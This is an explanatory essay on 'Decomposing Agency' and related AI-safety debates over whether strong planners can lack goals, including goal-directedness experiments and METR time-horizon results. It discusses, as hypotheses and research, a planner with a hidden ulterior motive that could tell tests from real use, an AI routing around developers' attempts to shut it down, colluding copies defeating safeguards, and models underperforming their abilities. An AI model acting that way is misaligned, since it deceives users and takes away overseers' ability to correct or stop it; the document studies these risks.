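# "Decomposing Agency" by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas: capable AI without goals of its own

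## What the essay claims and the familiar cases it argues from

"Decomposing Agency" is an essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas about what makes something an agent and whether the parts of agency can come from separate systems. It appeared on 11 July 2024 in Cotton-Barratt's Substack newsletter, *Strange Cities*, and on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, where people concerned with AI risk publish. The newsletter's archive credits only the two of them, not Rose Hadshar, under whose name some readers look for the essay.

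Much thinking about advanced AI starts by imagining a very clever person and then adjusts for the fact that the person is a machine. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas object that this method assumes facts about people that need not hold for AI, and they single out unity. A human being is a unitary agent, meaning that a single, practically indivisible system wants things, understands its surroundings, makes plans and carries them out. Talk of "AI agents" tends to assume that future AI will also be unitary, with one model in place of the person. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas regard unitary agents as a special case among many more possibilities, including components that have some features of agency but are not themselves agents, and decomposed agents, which people assemble from separate systems.

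"Decomposing Agency" uses the word "agent" roughly in the sense of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Something is an agent if an observer can predict it more easily by treating it as having beliefs and desires that guide its actions. Cats and countries both qualify. This test is based on behaviour seen from outside, so the desires don't have to be in any particular part of the system, or in the same part as the intelligence.

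The idea owes a good deal to Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology who has also written about the future of AI for many years. The acknowledgements name him as a major source of inspiration, and Cotton-Barratt later wrote in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* that the essay grew out of engaging with Drexler's views and talking to him. Cotton-Barratt says Drexler can seem "almost triggered" when people discuss "the AI" as though it had to be a unitary agent. Drexler attributes this habit to biology. Every intelligence people have met evolved, and organisms that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so people expect intelligence to come with built-in drives. He thinks agentic systems are possible, but that AI could transform the world without them.

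### The four features

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas list four features they expect an effective agent to have, and illustrate them with a person who wants tea. Goals are what the agent acts to achieve, in this case a cup of tea. Implementation capacity is the ability to act in the world, which the person has through their hands and legs. Situational awareness is understanding of the world that is relevant to the goals, such as where the person is, where the kettle is and what it takes to make tea. Planning capacity is the ability to choose actions that further the goals, given that understanding and the actions available. The person uses it to decide to go downstairs and put the kettle on.

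Some of these are broader than the example suggests. Implementation capacity includes tools, money, influence and employees. Employees are agents themselves, but "Decomposing Agency" takes the pragmatic view that it often makes sense to count a worker, including their planning and local knowledge, as a sophisticated part of the employer's capacity to act. Money is harder to classify because spending it usually means trading with other systems, and it is unclear whether those systems belong inside or outside the agent's boundary. Goals need not amount to a precise utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). The agent only has to intend the world to be different from how it is.

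"Decomposing Agency" claims only that these features are *potentially* separable, meaning that there are possible agents in which they stay cleanly apart. In a unitary agent, they may form an "intertwined mess" that nobody could pull apart. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expressly make no strong claims about how easy or useful it would be to build any particular kind of system. They do think there is a coherent sense in which a system could produce useful plans for a user's goals without having goals of its own in any meaningful sense. They also think it "pretty likely" that by default people will use advanced AI to build systems all across this space, although deliberate choices could keep some regions of it empty. About a year later, one of them commented that the essay asked far more questions than it answered, and that its main use so far had been as a background model for avoiding confused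 assumptions.

### Four familiar divisions

Decomposed agency is already common among people, and the essay argues from examples of it. In each, an agent or institution has some of the four features and gets the others from somebody else.

| Arrangement | Goals | Situational awareness | Planning capacity | Implementation capacity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning advisor | Actor | Actor | Advisor | Actor | A coach or therapist; a chatbot |
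| Planning oracle | Passive actor | Oracle | Oracle | Passive actor | A management consultant; a board and its firm |
| Agentic tool | User | User for the wider picture, tool for local detail | Tool, within the task | Tool | An employee with a design brief; a voice assistant |
| Autonomous agent | Patient | Agent | Agent | Agent | The doctor of a comatose patient; an executor of a will |

A person consulting a planning advisor first has to describe the decision. A chatbot in this role knows the user's circumstances only from what the user types. A planning oracle provides its own understanding of the situation as well as the plan. A doctor does this by running tests, reaching a diagnosis and prescribing treatment for the patient to follow at home. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas imagine a medical AI that could do the same after training on which recommendations led to good outcomes for patients.

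The oddest example is a publicly traded company and its board, because the company has a goal but is not a full agent. It is a legal entity with no mind. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas give its goal as maximising shareholder value, and its directors owe a duty to that goal. The board decides and the company formally acts, for instance by appointing a chief executive. The company could not pursue its goal without the people who plan on its behalf.

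A spade supplies only implementation capacity, while an agentic tool supplies more. An employee asked to build a website may not know why the company wants it, but the employer expects them to handle the problems that come up along the way. In the last arrangement, the patient has only goals. "Decomposing Agency" says that much discussion of aligned superintelligent AI seems to assume something like this arrangement, with humanity as the patient.

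In all four cases the goals stay with the party that the arrangement serves, and the cases differ in how much else that party hands over. If each feature has exactly one holder, there are seven ways to divide four features between two systems. The four cases cover four of these, and the spade is a fifth. A scout who only reports what is there would be a sixth, and the seventh would pair a principal who sets the goals and makes the plans with a subordinate who knows the ground and acts. Divisions among three or four systems add seven more. The agentic tool doesn't fit neatly into this count, because user and tool each supply some of the situational awareness, and "Decomposing Agency" leaves open how best to treat a feature that several systems share.

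### Planning as a function, written goals and scaffolding

For AI, the important row is the one in which planning stands alone. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest thinking of planning capacity as a function. It takes a description of a choice situation and a goal, and it returns a description of an action that will be at least somewhat effective in pursuit of the goal. In symbols,

a = P(s, g)

where s is the situation, g the goal and a the action. The goal is an input. Feed P the same situation with a different goal and a different action comes out; nothing in the definition requires P to favour one goal over another, or to do anything about a once it has computed it. Google Maps already works this way for a narrow class of problems, with the destination as g and the route as a. A planning oracle differs in the source of s, which the oracle fills in from its own knowledge while the client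 supplies only g.

The definition specifies only the inputs and outputs, not how the system gets from one to the other, so a system could compute P and still have ulterior motives, goals of its own or of its maker's that distort the plans. In 2024, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas judged that AI was not yet strong at general-purpose planning, which made the worry somewhat remote. Models have since become much better at planning.

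If the planner has no goals, it must be given them in a usable form, the simplest of which is text. An agent built on a large language model (LLM) typically calls an instance of the model with a written goal, and "Decomposing Agency" suggests that decomposed agents could keep working this way. The essay also mentions that developers could train a classifier to accept certain kinds of outcome, then set the goal of reaching outcomes it would accept. Goals can also be implicit in a system that learned by reinforcement, that is, by trial and reward, though such goals are harder to extract and inspect. The essay argues that writing goals down need not make them permanent, because a document can provide for its own replacement, much as an employer's instructions can tell a subordinate when to come back and ask.

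Scaffolding is whatever connects the subsystems, including the data structures that carry information between them. Programmers already use the word for the software that turns an LLM into an agent, but the essay also applies it to the user interfaces and programming interfaces through which people and services reach such functions today. LLMs can exchange free text, but large organisations often find unstructured text an inefficient way to pass information up and down, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suspect the same will be true of decomposed agents. They think it quite plausible that scaffolding will be the bottleneck.

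*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a more detailed account of this layer in current systems. The user states a goal as text. A program around the model, the runtime, composes a prompt from the goal, a list of tools and the results so far. The model replies with reasoning and a proposed action. The runtime parses the proposal, runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt, and the loop repeats until a stopping condition holds. The runtime also determines which tools exist, what counts as success, how to recover from errors and what the system remembers. LLM agents can therefore be separated into parts, but the parts don't quite match the essay's four-part scheme. Memory is part of situational awareness, and a standard of success is part of a goal, so some of the scheme's features are in the scaffolding itself.

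### How far the human cases reach

The familiar examples show that the four-part description of agency fits arrangements people really use, that such arrangements can work well, and that something can have a goal with almost no ability to plan for it. The company board, for example, is a counterexample to the view that agency must come in one piece.

The human cases are limited evidence about AI, because every human adviser in the table has goals, such as a career, a family, or getting paid. "Decomposing Agency" acknowledges this and says that professional excellence often means setting those goals aside for the client's. A mixture of character, professional norms, law and incentives keeps a consultant's ambitions out of the advice. The essay makes the same point about doctors and executors, saying that mostly incentives align them with the people they act for. These cases therefore show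 planners who restrain their desires, whereas the essay's subtitle, "capabilities without desires", describes planners that have none. Its clearest example of such a planner is Google Maps, which is far from a general-purpose planner. The human cases can't settle whether training would produce a strong planner that has no goals or one that merely sets them aside, because that depends on how AI develops.

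### Do the parts work as well apart?

One commenter on LessWrong liked the scheme but doubted that the features separate so neatly. Control theorists have long described a loop of observing, understanding, deciding and acting. The essay's "situational awareness" combines the first two steps, and its goals and planning capacity are both aspects of the third. The commenter added that some kinds of awareness suit some goals better than others. A capable agent also plans ways to improve its awareness, such as going to look or running a test, and for that it needs its goals and its ability to act. The features can still be in different subsystems, but parts combined arbitrarily should work less well than parts that have adapted to each other. The commenter thought the record of bureaucracies supported this, but found it "hard to say how much less".

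One author conceded in a reply that the place of perception was one of the biggest things the essay had glossed over. "Decomposing Agency" makes a similar point in its list of open questions: "situational awareness" covers an encyclopedia, a camera that the agent can point, and the knowledge that *this* is the ball to keep an eye on, which are three quite different things. The author also had doubts about splitting observation from understanding, since human vision seems to reach consciousness already interpreted, presumably because that is more efficient.

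*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* bases the objection on a comparison with brains, where prediction serves control. Fast circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem stabilise posture and breathing, and newer circuits modulate them without replacing them, so the parts that predict constantly exchange signals with the parts that move muscles, store memories and register errors. Developers built LLM agents in the opposite order, first training a model to predict text and then fitting controls around it. The model and its controls can communicate only through a narrow channel of text or structured commands. This makes the agents brittle, because superficial changes to a prompt template or a memory format can change behaviour even when the task stays the same. It also makes them poorly calibrated, because a model that learned mainly from records of what people did may produce a fluent description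 of a course of action and still wrongly predict whether it can carry it out.

The same split has advantages that a brain lacks. Developers can log what passes through the channel, restrict the tools, and run calculations in ordinary code that they can test. The paper calls the design neither a mistake nor a guarantee of robustness, and acknowledges that nobody knows which features of brains are necessary for the abilities that artificial agents still lack. It argues from neuroscience and other people's experiments. It does not measure how much a division reduces performance, so the commenter's "how much less" remains unquantified.

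It does, however, contain a point that weakens the coupling objection. The boundary between model and runtime concerns how the system runs, so developers can keep it while training the model in any way they like, including by reinforcement from its own actions. The parts can therefore adapt to each other without merging. Such training reduces the drawbacks of the split but doesn't remove the narrow channel. The objection applies more to an open market in interchangeable planners and goal-holders than to separation as such.

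### Agents as persistent boundaries

A second commenter wanted a different starting point altogether. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience on which, as *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* explains it, agents have strong prior expectations of observations that favour their survival. A person expects to be adequately hydrated, and drinks to make the expectation true. On this approach an agent is first of all a boundary that persists. The formal tool is the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced: a set of states B that screens off an interior A from an exterior E, so that

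p(A, E | B) = p(A | B) × p(E | B)

Once the state of the boundary B is known, the inside carries no further information about the outside. A cubic metre of air has many internal states but soon disperses. A rock keeps its boundary but, the commenter argued, has no interior in the relevant sense, because a push on its surface travels straight through. A living thing has both a lasting boundary and an interior. Computer programs fall somewhere in between, since their boundaries last mainly because people maintain them.

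The commenter added that an agent can persist only if it can observe and learn about its environment, and said that mathematics showed this. Others disputed the claim. One had looked for the proof and found only one section of one paper by Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind the theory. The example there did not obviously generalise, and hundreds of later citations led back to it. A self-described sceptic offered the counterexample that bacteria in a perfectly uniform environment would eventually lose any machinery for sensing it, yet would go on regulating themselves and reproducing. A third tested the definition on black holes, which often meet definitions of agency that were not meant to include them. The first commenter speculated in reply that a black hole might indeed be a kind of agent, and had already acknowledged that the mathematics is the same for both sides of a blanket, so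 it cannot by itself identify which side is the agent.

Philosophers have raised a related complaint. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* traces the concept from its origin in statistical modelling to active inference and finds persistent confusion about it. A blanket is well understood as a device for simplifying a model, but in that role it supports few philosophical conclusions. It could support many more if it were a real edge around an organism or a mind, but that reading requires strong additional assumptions that are not part of the formula.

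The most important exchange for the essay began with a reply suggesting that people mostly meet agents that preserve themselves because those are the ones that last without help. The reply added that AI could persist for other reasons, such as somebody finding it useful and keeping it running. The proponent agreed, and called such systems powerful "smart-tools" that are dangerous in their own way without being agents. This brings the two positions close together, since on both, a planning oracle that people maintain has no boundary of its own to defend. The proponent still claimed that any AI capable of improving itself with complete independence must maintain a boundary and so must be an agent, but did not derive this claim.

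There may be no single correct definition of agency. *Agency is not a natural kind*, a later LessWrong post, treats agency as a lens people use to make sense of messy systems. In the comments, its author compares this to Derek Parfit's view that questions about personal identity are really questions about other, more basic facts. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on anthropology and sociology to dispute treating agency purely as a property of an individual. Both views fit decomposing agency better than searching for its essence. If agency is shorthand for other facts about how a system decides and acts, then the four features are a first attempt to identify those facts, and a system that has the other three but no goals need not be a borderline agent.

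## Theoretical arguments over whether a strong planner can lack goals of its own

Defining planning as a function allows for a planner without goals of its own, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a strong one. *Decomposing Agency* treats these as separate questions. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think planning without ulterior motives is entirely possible in principle, because people already do it. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to burgle the house. Anyone preparing against an adversary has to plan this way, imagining what someone with different goals and resources would do.

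Cotton-Barratt and Douglas see two ways a planner could acquire ulterior motives in practice. Developers might find it hard to train strong general-purpose planning without accidentally training in some goal-directed tendency, or they might insert a motive on purpose. Not every bias counts as an ulterior motive. A friend who would never suggest breaking the law gives advice that reflects the friend's values, but Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think a refusal to consider certain plans is unlikely to turn into active power-seeking.

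### A route planner with a hidden preference

An invented example shows how an ulterior motive can escape notice. Route A takes 20 minutes, and Route B takes 24 but passes a sponsor's shop. The developer has given the route planner a hidden 5-minute bonus for passing the shop, so it scores B at 24 − 5 = 19 and recommends it, adding four minutes to the driver's trip. If Route B took 26 minutes, its score would be 21, and the planner would recommend A, as would a planner without the bonus.

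Let d be the number of minutes by which the shop route is slower. The biased planner and an unbiased one disagree only when d is between 0 and 5. Suppose testers try trips for which d is equally likely to fall anywhere from −30 to 30. Each trip has a 5 in 60 chance of exposing the bias. The probability that ten trips all fail to expose it is (11/12)^10, or about 42 per cent, and for fifty trips it is about 1 per cent. Random testing would therefore expose the bias fairly soon. It would be much less effective against a bonus that applied to one trip in a thousand, or against a planner that could tell a test from a real trip.

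This planner is biased but not dangerous, because it scores one trip at a time and the bonus gives it no reason to influence the next one. A planner that chose its answers to maximise visits to the shop over a whole year would have reason to keep drivers' trust, to recommend A to drivers who were likely to check, and to stop the developer from removing the bonus. Much of the theoretical dispute is about whether training for strong planning tends to produce goals that extend this far beyond the question asked.

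### Drexler's argument from selection

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that capable AI systems do not have goals of their own by default. Evolution selects whole organisms that survive and reproduce, which produces the built-in drives that people have come to expect of any intelligence. Machine learning instead selects parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently, and training methods and data that yield useful systems. None of this selection rewards an individual system for continuing to exist.

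It is often unclear what would count as the individual. An application may call dozens of models, each for only a moment. Copies of a deployed system may pool what they learn through shared updates, so knowledge persists even though no single entity does. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly distinguishes two senses of "goal": the drives of an evolved creature, which hold in every context and belong to a self it tries to preserve, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of a digital system.

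Drexler accepts that AI systems can behave as though they had drives. Language models learn from text by people who value their lives and seek power, and can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them to. Reinforcement learning, architectures that maintain a goal over time, and economic competition could also lead to goal-directed behaviour. He calls all this "contingent agency". He thinks developers and governments can do something about it because it depends on particular conditions, and that this would be much harder if drives came with intelligence itself.

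He likens AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, which people select for usefulness and not for survival in the wild. The comparison doesn't fit his title well, since breeding changed what dogs want but did not stop them wanting things. His argument is strong against the assumption that intelligence brings a survival instinct, but weaker against the idea that goals come from the training tasks, because he agrees that training selects for performance on tasks. If the tasks are long and full of setbacks, training may select for persistence too.

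### Soares's argument from long tasks

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, made that case in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). By his behaviourist definition, a system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start talking about its goals, whatever its internal mechanism. A good chess program meets the definition within chess, because it steers the game towards checkmate however the opponent moves.

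Soares considers skill at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects, and wanting, in the behaviourist sense, to be more or less the same thing. The world in which these tasks take place is far larger than a chessboard, mostly out of view and full of surprises. To succeed, a system must notice each obstacle, find a way round it and return to the same target, which is wanting in this sense. If it pursued something new after every setback, it would not reliably reach anything. On this account, the chatbots of 2023 showed few signs of desire because they were bad at long tasks, though models have since become far better at them.

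Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that a system need not want what its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected early humans for spreading their genes, but they wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Satisfying these wants also helped spread their genes until people invented contraception. An AI might similarly acquire a mix of wants whose pursuit served the training target only during training. If its developers then tried to switch it off, they would be an obstacle to what it wanted, and it would be very good at getting around obstacles.

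Some of these steps are more secure than others. The link between long tasks and steering is nearly true by definition. The claim about mismatched wants is a prediction about training, and the conclusion about shutdown also assumes that skill at getting around ordinary obstacles will extend to getting around the people in charge. A later LessWrong review of the post accepted the first link but objected that the post ignored well-known ways to avoid the problem. An AI might want to finish a long project but want even more to act with integrity. Its wants might be structured so that betrayal never looks attractive. Or people could use oracles and keep humans in the loop, instead of building systems that carry out long projects autonomously.

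In an earlier comment, which a participant quoted in the discussion, Soares argued against relying on oracles because a complete plan for a chaotic world is too big to write down. As an invented example, if each of twenty successive experiments has three possible outcomes, the plan has to cover 3^20 sequences of results, about 3.5 billion. The planner would have to work out in advance what the results of each sequence meant and how to revise its theories. An oracle given such a problem may be useless because it finds no plan or runs out of memory and time. It may return a plan that includes running a reasoner as events unfold, and then people have to align that reasoner. Or it may ask for new observations and return one step at a time. Soares thinks people then have to align the oracle itself, and that calling it an "oracle" only reassures them.

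He raised a related objection to Drexler's proposal to divide AI into separate services. He argued that either the division leaves out the core of intelligence and the services are too weak to matter, or one service is intelligent enough to pose the whole alignment problem by itself.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that a system could be good at answering "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. He proposed testing this by asking the same system about Y. It might still pursue whatever it was pursuing before, or it might apply its knowledge of actions and consequences to the new question. A language model asked how to achieve something will suggest ways round the obstacles, and these may be good enough to complete a long task. Christiano did not think this was the kind of wanting that arguments about AI risk depend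 on.

He did expect more powerful systems to want things, but for another reason. He thought a system that gets high reward in many different contexts is especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. This tendency should grow with competence in general and has no special connection to the length of tasks. He also complained that Soares's view had not produced predictions that could count against it. A participant answered with a test that Soares had once proposed, which was to train a model on text from before 1990 and see whether it could devise on its own the indirect methods of specifying human values that alignment researchers later invented. Soares himself had called this only tangentially a test of the relevant ability. It would measure originality and provide little evidence about whether the model had goals.

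Another participant discussed the one-step-at-a-time oracle, which people could ask for the best action at every stage and which might care only about giving a good answer. Suppose a project lasts six months and a human reviewer rates each hour of the AI's work by how promising it looks. Training on those ratings seems more likely to produce a system that aims at the reviewer's approval than at the outcome six months away. The participant accepted that such a system might perform worse than one trained on the final outcome, but did not say how much worse.

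### The planner and the loop around it

A defender of Soares replied that a system which wants what its prompt tells it to want still wants something. The defender granted that such a system would be very safe, but said Soares's title covers any wanting, not just the hidden or uncontrollable kind. The defender preferred to settle that point first and then argue about whether the wants would stay visible and controllable, which the defender doubted if developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning. The two nearly agreed by the end, since both could accept that language-model agents already pursue goals, that they will become more competent, and that it would be increasingly frightening if their goals conflicted with people's.

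Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear which system each side is describing. An agent built around a planner repeats the step

a_t = P(s_t, g)

where s_t is the situation at time t and g stays fixed. As the situation changes, the loop keeps producing actions that lead back towards g, so the loop as a whole wants g in the behaviourist sense. If somebody replaces g with another goal, the same planner steers towards that instead. Soares's definition fits the loop, while Christiano's question is about P. One commenter put it in nearly these terms: a box drawn around the language model alone might show no worrying wants, while a box drawn around the model and its scaffolding could show plenty.

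The University of Michigan working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system with a certain kind of internal architecture. Steering past obstacles is a process that several components can carry out together. Whether the planner has goals of its own is a question about the architecture. The paper also notes that since the 1950s researchers have often described machine intelligence informally as the problem-solving ability of humans. Anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals rules out intelligence without goals from the start. Drexler rejects such definitions as too narrow, because writing an insightful answer to a question is, in his view, surely intelligent.

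Christiano's test also gives a more exact idea of an ulterior motive. Suppose the planner chooses the action a with the highest value of

U_g(a) + b × V(a)

where U_g measures how well the action serves the user's goal, V measures something else, and b is the weight that V receives. In the route example, U_g is the travel time with a minus sign, V is 1 for a route past the shop and 0 otherwise, and b is 5. A new destination changes U_g but leaves the bonus in place. An ulterior motive shows up as a pull towards the same outcome whatever goal the user supplies.

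The remaining disagreement is about training. Soares's claim about mismatched wants, together with his objection to separate services, implies that a planner strong enough for the hardest projects will have a substantial b. Drexler and Christiano think this doesn't follow from strength at planning. The definition of wanting doesn't settle this disagreement, because the loop would look equally persistent in either case.

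### Instrumental convergence without a goal in the planner

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Drexler points out that it applies only to systems that act on final goals, and that many discussions extend it to anything sufficiently intelligent. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a review of the philosophical arguments, adds that the thesis may hold only weakly, or may not hold for the goals that advanced AI is likely to have. A commenter on *Decomposing Agency* drew the hopeful conclusion that a planner without final goals would avoid instrumental convergence.

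That is true of the planner's own conduct but not of its plans. Suppose a user asks for the plan most likely to keep a factory running for a year. Plans that build up large cash reserves, secure control of suppliers and make the machines hard to switch off will succeed in more of the situations the planner considers. The planner will rank them highly because they serve the user's goal, even though it has no stake in the factory. A person who reads the whole plan can reject those parts, but someone who receives it one step at a time may not recognise them, and a program that executes each step automatically won't check for them. Giving the planner no goals of its own therefore removes one source of power-seeking, but the user's goals can still lead to it.

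### Scientist AI

One response is to build a system that doesn't plan at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system would supply situational awareness, and people or other systems would supply the other three features. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and design experiments, and developers could use it to check the actions that AI agents propose and block the dangerous ones.

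Several parts of the design are meant to prevent agency. The training objective doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. It has a single best solution, the correct probability of each answer given the question and its context, so more computing power should bring the system closer to that solution. Users can ask questions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. This should keep it from, say, helping to bring about an election result by predicting it.

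Bengio and colleagues accept that somebody could turn the system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and then feeding it what happened after each action. It would take little extra machinery, because a predictor and a search together make a planner:

P(s, g) = the action a for which p(g | s, a) is highest

Here p(g | s, a) is the probability of reaching goal g if somebody takes action a in situation s. A Scientist AI could estimate each such probability as it would answer any other question, and a short program could compare the answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for technical guardrails, security and regulation as well.

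The most detailed criticism on LessWrong came from a commenter called Raymond D, who is very probably Raymond Douglas, the co-author of "Decomposing Agency". The forum byline of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Raymond D and colleagues, uses that name where the paper itself lists Raymond Douglas. Raymond D liked the direction but thought the proposal drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. The proposal contrasts a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier that only learns from observations. Raymond D argued that one could train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality, then turn it into a chess player by calling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", without changing the model.

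Douglas also doubted that the safeguards would hold at superhuman levels. Several world models might fit all the data but disagree about matters nobody can check, which would leave the system some freedom in choosing its answers. Asking the system about an imagined world would fail as a safeguard if copies of the system colluded. A model that learned to predict deceptive agents might apply what it had learned to itself. Douglas also thought that once a system's answers have any consistent way of affecting the world, it is easy to build part of an agent by accident, so people may not easily be able to avoid creating agents.

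The main reply came from someone who said the paper's arguments were Bengio's views and offered a separate defence. They argued that agency is a matter of degree and depends on training. A system trained on a company's share price, taking many actions a second over several years, would almost certainly become a powerful agent if it became competent at all. Reinforcement learning for current language models uses shorter episodes and less direct interaction with the world. At the other extreme, a system's training score depends directly on its answers and not on what the answers cause. Developers could still turn such a system into an agent, for example by having it imitate an agent's outputs, but the replier thought this much less likely. Douglas agreed that there was a spectrum and that the proposals moved systems away from agency.

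Another commenter pointed out an effect that could offset this. If agency helps with a task such as curing cancer, a less agentic system will need more computing power to be equally capable, and the extra computing power may bring back some of the agency. Nobody in the discussion knew which effect would be larger.

Others claimed that acting on an oracle's advice makes it an agent. The reply was that an agent's outputs are dangerous because they aim at an outcome even when people try to prevent it, so they have to adapt to what people will do. A truthful oracle chooses its answers by a standard that doesn't depend on how people respond, except when a prediction fulfils itself. This is a good defence of the oracle, but not of everything people might build with one. A commenter imagined asking an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installing the answer. The answer could be true and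 the robot would still steer towards the goal in the question. A comment on *Decomposing Agency* gives a more ordinary case, an oracle chained to a system that selects content for users. With enough optimisation power, the combination could distort what people see in strange and harmful ways, even with no drive to preserve itself and little awareness of its situation.

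## What experiments and working AI systems show

"Decomposing Agency" reports no experiments, and it describes AI as of July 2024. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas thought AI was weak at general planning and performed poorly in situations unlike its training data. They had not yet seen it build useful theories or new sets of concepts.

The claim about planning no longer holds. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their ability by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable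 Tasks* (2026), the time horizon of leading models in METR's original plot doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities have continued to grow exponentially.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the estimate starts with how long a human expert takes over each task. METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures, which amounts to

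p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. The curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error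 as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a measured horizon of 10 hours between about 4 and 23 hours.

Progress looks weaker on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

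Better planning makes ulterior motives a more pressing worry. But a time horizon describes a whole agent, including its tools and the loop that keeps calling the model. An agent that completes a long task despite many setbacks wants to complete it in the behaviourist sense, more or less by definition. Its time horizon doesn't show whether the model itself has goals that would persist if the prompt changed.

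### Ability and effort

One experiment tried to measure the pursuit of a goal separately from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model that does its best scores high, and a strong model that slacks off scores low. The formula is

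GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the best average result the model could get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose that random choices build a tower 15 cm high on average, that the model's measuring skill is good enough for 17 cm, and that its towers average 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

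Estimating R* is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of three to five toy blocks and chose tasks that break into steps. They tested each model on the steps separately, then ran 10,000 simulations of how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every step as well as it had in isolation. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring them with an unreliable ruler. The error in each reading had a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging 16 readings cuts this to 0.2 cm, so a model pursuing the goal should measure many times. In another task, the model had to build two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a passage from Wikipedia as a distraction.

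No model was fully goal-directed on the measuring task. All of them took fewer readings when measuring was a step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but continued without taking more. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, far too close together for single readings to show which block was taller.

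A model's goal-directedness score can differ from its task performance. No model built the equal towers perfectly when its actions could go wrong, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they could build a specified set of towers almost perfectly on its own, but did no better than other models on the larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, and that order largely matched the results of a separate test of whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower.

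This gives some support for treating the capacity to plan and the pursuit of goals as different features, though it doesn't show that goals come only from outside the model. A model did better when its system prompt told it to "really go for it" and worse when the prompt was discouraging, so effort depends partly on the prompt. But encouragement did not bring the model up to its full ability, and the stable ranking suggests that each model has a typical level of effort across tasks.

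Everitt and colleagues tested only whether models pursued the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and that such an aim could compete with careful measurement. In the notation of the previous section, a score below 1 might come from a competing term b × V(a), from inattention, or from a failure to see how the steps fit together. A model that scored 1 could still have an ulterior motive that did not conflict with stacking blocks. The team ran the tests in March and April 2025, mostly on models released in 2024, and left out reasoning models because those often made up the environment's replies.

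### What a correlation with adaptability can show

In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues looked for small tests that could predict how well agents will do on long tasks. They guessed that long tasks depend on simpler abilities, such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and wrote programs that generate tests of each. A test of adaptability borrowed from developmental psychology correlated with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, at r = 0.95, and three other tests correlated at more than 0.8. Their model predicted SWE-bench scores correctly but with large error bars, and they call the results preliminary.

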